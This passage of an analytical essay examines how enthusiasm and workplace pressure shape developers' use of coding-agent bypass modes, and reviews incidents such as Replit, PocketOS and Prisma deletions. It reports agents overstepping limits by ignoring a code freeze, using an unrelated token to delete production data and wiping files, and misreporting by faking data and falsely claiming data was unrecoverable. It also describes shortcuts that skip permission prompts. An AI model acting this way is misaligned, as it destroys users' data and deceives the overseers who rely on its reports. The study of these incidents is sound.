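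At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of the 250 heaviest AI users among more than 85,000 staff, with titles such as "Token Legend". The leaderboard closed two days after news of it came out, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). Twenty-six employees have since sued Meta, alleging that it considered their AI use when choosing whom to lay off and kept counting that use while they were on sick or parental leave.

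Other employers set quotas. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) describes an internet company in Shenzhen where programmers must generate more than 80% of their code with AI or risk a worse quarterly review. Programmers there complain when the tracking system counts AI-written code as handwritten. The article attributes many such rules to managers' fear of missing out. It also mentions workers who deliberately leave AI's mistakes uncorrected because they fear losing their jobs if AI learns to do the work properly.

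Surveys suggest that managers are often the most enthusiastic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), based on more than 900 responses from the newsletter's readers, found leaders more positive about AI than engineers. In April, Stack Overflow found that 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. LeadDev's *The engineering leadership report 2026* (2026) found that the share of engineering leaders who treated internal AI use as a priority rose from 45% to 77%, while 41% said their team was less motivated than a year earlier.

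Workplace pressure to use AI is far from universal. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed 56 experienced developers. Among those with employers, 30% said their company encouraged AI use, while 25% said it allowed AI only with significant restrictions. The sample is very small and came from 3,000 invitations.

The closest evidence linking pressure to loose checking comes from the survey by Wu and colleagues, which found a weak correlation between pressure to keep up and approving code without fully understanding it. One respondent complained that AI added more work than it saved and wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Developers who struggled to monitor agents alongside other work were more likely to say that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working (correlation 0.371). Wu and colleagues do not report whether pressure correlated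 with approving commands without close review.

Pressure and enjoyment can affect the same person. About a quarter of respondents agreed both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Their answers about enjoyment alone would have made them look like enthusiasts.

### Warning names and easy shortcuts

Vendors give different names to the setting that lets an agent act without asking for approval. Those who call it "YOLO" acknowledge the risk but make a joke of it, while Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the name of its flag. *Part II*, an online guide to working with agents, praises that name as honest about what the developer gives up. No study has tested whether developers who see the blunter name use the setting less, or more safely.

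A warning in a name also works only while people see it. Builder Methods' *Claude Code YOLO mode (--dangerously-skip-permissions)* (2026), a lesson for people who build software with AI, presents the mode as worth using for most of them and teaches a shortcut to start it. The developer with six open sessions went further and made the ordinary command `claude` add the flag automatically, so skipping permission prompts takes no extra thought. According to Docker, pressing Ctrl+Y in Gemini CLI turns on YOLO mode in the middle of a task, when a developer is likely to be most impatient.

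Some users want even fewer confirmation prompts. In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity complained that confirmation boxes still appeared after they had chosen the most permissive settings, and asked for a single switch for "power users who understand the risks". The user had already installed an extension meant to accept the prompts automatically. A vendor that makes bypass mode hard to reach may therefore lead determined users to use tools it does not control.

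GitHub lets administrators forbid Copilot's bypass mode across a company, so an employer can take the choice away from developers. The same employer may also be setting targets for AI use, which can give developers a reason to run as many agents as possible even when they aren't allowed to run them unchecked.

Vendors also teach by example. In February 2026, Anthropic published an account of several Claude agents building a C compiler. According to *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, the published script ran Claude in bypass mode in an endless loop, with a note to use a container. This was consistent with Anthropic's safety advice, but a reader could easily remember the impressive result and forget the note. Anthropic also earns more when people run more agents for longer.

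Smaller companies use the same excitement to sell products. PromptLayer's *Claude dangerously skip permissions* urges readers to put Claude in a container, "flip on YOLO mode, and go to bed", though it warns of "chaos" for anyone who skips the container. The article also promotes the company's own tool for tracking what agents do.

Other advice is less careful. Phoenix, in *YOLO Mode Configuration*, writes that the flag "sounds scary" but is safe when combined with tests, automatic code checks and version control, and promises ten times fewer interruptions. Those measures can catch bad code and restore a project's files, but they can't undo a password leak or restore a deleted folder that was never under version control.

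People who post about bypass mode are unlikely to be typical of those who have tried it. Someone whose agent solved a hard problem while they had breakfast has much more reason to write about it than someone who found the mode unhelpful and turned the prompts back on. Even large surveys have this problem. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* reproduces a summary of a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, in which the organisers warn that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

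## What incident reports show about risk taken before and after harm

Some developers post about their coding agents for days before something goes wrong, leaving a dated record of their feelings about the tool that surveys rarely capture. If enthusiasm leads people to accept more risk, some accidents should happen after a developer has praised an agent and given it access that a less excited person would have refused. To check this, a reader needs to know what the agent could access, whether anyone was approving its actions, what the developer had written about it, what the damage was and what the developer did next, but few reports cover all of this.

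### Jason Lemkin and Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community and events business for founders of software companies. In July 2025, he set out to build a working app in roughly 30 days without a developer. He used Replit, a service whose agent writes a program, publishes it and manages its database, and posted about the project daily on X.

His early posts were enthusiastic. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes one from July 12, in which he called publishing an app a "pure dopamine hit". In the same SaaStr post, he warned that getting an app ready for commercial use was a different matter. On July 17, he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan and expected to spend about $8,000 a month, but he was "not even mad about it".

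Here, an enthusiastic user accepted a high financial cost, and he knew the amount. The danger to his data was much harder to see.

He had warnings that the agent was unreliable. Gizmodo reports that by the fourth day the agent had started overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs. He later complained that it had spent a whole day covering up bugs with fake data and false reports. According to Tom's Hardware, he was still positive on balance at the end of the day before he discovered the deletion, partly because he liked the agent's writing and its responses to his ideas.

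On July 18, he posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ran unauthorised commands after its database queries came back empty.

In his account for SaaStr, Lemkin writes that he told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop making changes, but that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. It also had no planning mode in which he could discuss ideas without risking changes. Lemkin had not switched off a safeguard. His instructions were only text for the model to follow, and nothing blocked the agent when it ignored them.

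He also had not realised that Replit used a single database for both testing and the live app, a mistake that someone with no enthusiasm for Replit could easily have made. Enthusiasm better explains why he kept building after the agent had repeatedly misled him. The daily posts gave him another reason to continue, because giving up would have ended a public challenge.

Replit's rollback feature restored the database the next day, although the agent had told Lemkin that it could not restore it. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's introductory documentation, a rollback also reversed database changes, and wondered whether Lemkin had trusted the model's output too readily or was provoking people for attention. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes the magazine Fast Company's judgment that this was not a catastrophic software failure.

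Lemkin's case fits the idea that enthusiasm raises the benefit people expect, which keeps them going despite visible problems. It gives less support to the idea that enthusiasm hid the danger from him, since he saw enough of it to forbid changes eleven times. He is an investor and founder who was building without a developer, and a professional programmer might have asked about the database on the first day.

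### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026. Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service used for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

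To do this, the agent needed an API token, a long password that lets a program give commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups Railway kept in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. The companies did much of the emergency work, though they had no say in what the agent could access.

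In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company kept separate disaster backups at another site and recovered all of the data. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

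Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that this option wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both agree that this token could do far more than its purpose required.

Crane does not mention which approval setting Cursor was using. A permission prompt might have helped. The command contained `volumeDelete` and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so a developer who read it would have had good reason to refuse, even without knowing that the volume held live data. But the prompt would have made no difference if Crane had already allowed the agent to run such commands, or if someone approved this one without reading it.

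His account contains no earlier praise for the agent, but he stresses that PocketOS was using "the best model the industry sells", with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. This could mean that he trusted the agent because of the model and the rules. However, he wrote it after the deletion, to answer the objection that he should have bought a better model, so it is weak evidence of what he felt on the Friday morning. Even if he did trust the agent, that would not show he was excited about it.

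The agent's own explanation is weak evidence too. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model can give a plausible explanation after the fact that doesn't match what led to the action. Replit's agent was just as definite when it wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered.

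Later versions of the PocketOS story changed important details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service and then looked for the backups to delete them too. In Crane's account, the agent used a Railway token, and one command deleted both the database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, correctly reports that the company recovered its data but wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor.

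The error about the backups makes the agent's behaviour look more deliberate and hides a practical lesson. A company needs to limit the agent's credentials if the agent seeks out backups to delete. But if the backups disappear because they are stored in the same volume as the data, the company needs a copy somewhere else, whatever credentials the agent has.

### A comparison command that emptied a database

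In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare two versions of the design. Prisma makes this comparison using a temporary "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live one.

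Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The agent stopped and reported the damage on its own. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site.

The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which looks like a harmless comparison. The only sign of danger was the database address in one of its options. Even an attentive developer might have approved it at a permission prompt, but a separate test database or a read-only login would have protected the data. The developer had given the agent broad freedom on a live system, but the project was not critical, so this may have been a reasonable choice with a bad result.

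In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another. The agent treated these links as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, and its file history could not be recovered.

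Other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the original post has since been deleted, which makes the story hard to check. SC Media UK based its article on TechRadar's, so it does not independently confirm the story.

A Codex user reported a similar loss on OpenAI's community forum, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The agent was working on project files when it began deleting data far outside the project folder. The user estimated that it removed more than 370 gigabytes, including personal files, installed programs and games.

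Willison (2026) reproduces a July statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex at OpenAI, about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when people had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automated review.

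Anthropic's internal log includes cases that might never have become public. An employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project), and it deleted branches on the shared server, although the employee may have meant only local ones. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. The published summary doesn't cover these employees' permission settings or how they felt about the tool.

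### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of these accidents had several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the harm or made it much smaller.

| Case | Were approval checks off? | Access that made the damage possible | State of the backups | Did the agent exceed its instructions? | Enthusiasm before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No enforceable check was available | Live database shared with testing | Rollback worked | Yes, repeatedly | Documented |
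| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unknown | Token with access to the whole account | Ordinary backups in the deleted volume, others elsewhere | Yes | Assumed |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Yes, for database work | Direct access to the live database | Partial | It had permission to fix the database but chose the wrong target | Assumed |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Unknown | Links from a test folder to live files | No remote copy, according to commenters | It misread the links | Assumed |
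| Codex on Windows | Unknown | Files outside the project | Unknown | Yes | Assumed |

Enthusiasm is documented in only one of these five cases and assumed in the other four. In that case, Lemkin's posts show that he was enthusiastic before the deletion, but not that he would have behaved differently if he had been less enthusiastic.

Turning off checks clearly contributed to the website case, many of the GPT-5.6 deletions, and many of the incidents reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. These cases provide evidence about permission settings but little about enthusiasm.

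In none of the five incidents is a person known to have approved the destructive command. People often approve dangerous commands in experiments, so such accidents surely happen, but they may rarely become public. Clicking "allow" is more embarrassing to admit than having an agent ignore an instruction, so people may leave the click out of their account, or they may not remember it.

Excessive access is the most consistent cause. In every case, the agent could reach something valuable that its task did not require it to change. Developers often give this access without feeling strongly about the agent. Crane had stored a token that he thought could only manage domains, and Lemkin did not know that his test database was also his live one. Enthusiasm could make people less likely to look for such problems, but so could a deadline or ignorance.

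### Cyera's 188 cases

To count these accidents, researchers at Cyera, a data security company, collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the press and online discussions (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*). They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, including 188 that they treat as the core of the problem.

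The article defines these 188 cases in one place as those in which an autonomous AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, and in another as those that directly involved a company's production systems. If an agent deleted a developer's only copy of an unreleased program, the incident would meet only the first definition.

The breakdown by type does not add up to 188 either. It lists 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, for a total of 218. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so.

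The collection may also count some events more than once. It includes three "separate incidents" in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. These seem at least as likely to be one story retold with different details as three companies losing exactly the same amount. According to the PocketOS entry, some recent data was permanently lost, although Railway had announced a full recovery weeks before Cyera published its article.

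Many of the cases involve systems other than coding agents, including stalled robotaxis, a customer-service chatbot that exposed records and a trading agent that lost 62% of its money in 17 days. The most relevant group is the 65 cases of deleted data or code, which Cyera attributes overwhelmingly to coding agents running without a confirmation step. In one, a user left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes and returned to find that it had deleted large parts of the computer's main drive.

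Cyera found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. It plausibly links the rise to wider use of coding agents. More use can produce more accidents even if each session becomes safer, and journalists and users report accidents more readily once the subject is popular. Cyera would need to divide the number of accidents by the amount of agent use to tell whether agents or their users became more dangerous.

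Cyera has a commercial interest in the result, because in the summer of 2026 it launched a product, Agent Guardian, to address the problem it had counted (*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III*, 2026). This does not make the count wrong, and Cyera may be right that many accidents never become public. The collection is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but the number 188 should carry little weight.

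*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by EMA, an industry analyst firm. If nearly two-thirds of enterprises have seen an agent go beyond its intended scope, public incident reports must capture a tiny fraction of such events. However, an agent that reformats an extra file has also gone beyond its scope, so the survey figure doesn't measure harm.

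### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of harmless sessions as well as harmful ones, but almost nobody posts about an agent that fixed a bug and deleted nothing. Sottiaux's statement about GPT-5.6 illustrates the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 accidental deletions happened in full-access mode. The accident reports would look the same whether 80% or 20% of all sessions used that mode. In the first case, full-access mode would be no more dangerous than the others, while in the second, an average session in it would be 16 times as likely to end in a deletion as a session in another mode.

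Enthusiasm can also look dangerous when it is not, if enthusiasts report more of their accidents than other developers do. Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 indifferent developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident, so that each group has about ten. Enthusiasts already post about their agents, so half of those who have an accident might publish what happened, compared with one in ten of the others. The public would then see about five accidents among enthusiasts and one among the other developers.

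Lemkin's accident was especially likely to become public because he was already posting every day. Those posts, which document his enthusiasm, also helped make the accident famous. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that his post about the deletion received almost 2.5 million views.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume and asked for help on the company's forum, in *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore already knew about the weakness that made the PocketOS accident so serious. The earlier loss, which involved no nine-second deletion by a famous AI model and no written "confession", attracted far less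 attention.

The people who report incidents also have reasons to emphasise some causes over others. Crane had contacted lawyers and devoted most of his account to the failures of Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab's reply promotes Railway's own tools for agents. Smith's version, which centres on a stolen key, comes from an interview with the head of a company that sells credential protection.

Hindsight also distorts how readers judge the risk. After the PocketOS deletion, one Railway customer wrote that others should be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Before the accident, Crane believed the token could only change web domains, and it was stored in a file that the agent had no reason to open. Many careful developers probably have something similar on their laptops. Crane's choice looks reckless because readers know what the agent found and did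 next.

To judge whether a choice was reckless, a reader would have to consider the many days when the same set-up caused no harm. The developer of the personal website gave an agent too much access by ordinary professional standards, but the site was a hobby and most of its contents were recoverable. If the agent had saved the developer weeks of work, giving it that access might have been worthwhile even counting the accident.

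### What people did after the damage

Lemkin was briefly angry, and 80 Level quotes him as writing, "I will never trust Replit again." He resumed using it on July 19 with less enthusiasm, and the next day he reported that the agent had broken another code freeze. By July 22, he had decided to keep using Replit because he knew it better than its competitors and did not expect them to be much safer.

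He had already spent more than 100 hours learning how Replit worked, and a new service would have brought new surprises. These are practical reasons to stay with Replit, and they could persuade even a developer who disliked every product on the market.

His enthusiasm returned anyway. In late 2025, he wrote for SaaStr (2025) that he had built more than ten apps in 125 days, that people had used them over 750,000 times, and that Replit's agent had become "part of my team". He had just presented these results at Replit.

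His view of the danger changed more than his use of the tool did. Soon after the deletion, he said AI safety had become "more visceral" to him. After building five apps, he wrote in SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* that security was the biggest risk for commercial software, and he warned that agents invent data and features. He advised readers to expect to spend a month on each app, 60% of it on testing. People can evidently keep relying on an agent that delights them even when they distrust what it reports.

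Replit's changes also meant that Lemkin could build ten more apps in much the same way as before with less risk of losing live data. Within 72 hours of the accident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, with the agent restricted to the test database by default. Replit also improved its restore feature and began adding a planning mode. Lemkin noted that the changes still did not enforce a code freeze.

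Railway made a similar change after the PocketOS deletion. Its API now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, as the dashboard already did. In a forum thread called *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, the company also said it was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could no longer remove both. Developers on Railway are now safer even if they haven't changed their agent or its permissions.

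Crane responded by asking for stronger limits outside the model. He wanted services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, restrict tokens to particular operations, and store backups away from the original data. He did not announce that PocketOS would stop using coding agents. He wrote his account while still dealing with the emergency, so it doesn't cover whether he later changed his own permission settings.

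Other people's accidents can also prompt precautions. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer wrote that they had added a second kind of backup after reading Crane's post. That precaution limits the damage without requiring anyone to read more prompts. The customer who blamed Crane for leaving a key in a file concluded instead that people who avoided his mistake had little to worry about.

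These responses come from a few people who chose to write about them, so they cannot show whether developers usually become stricter after harm. Lemkin wrote his later posts because he kept building, but a developer who lost a month of work and uninstalled the agent without telling anyone would not appear in the record. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, those who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, but many of them may never have been harmed themselves.

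Companies that make coding agents could study this with their own records. They could find users whose agent accidentally destroyed something and compare their permission settings in the months before and after with those of similar users who had no accident. The comparison group matters because people may tighten or loosen their settings over time anyway, and a product update can change everyone's defaults at once. Researchers would also need to count people who stopped using the agent or moved it into a sandbox, since neither change would show up in their permission settings.
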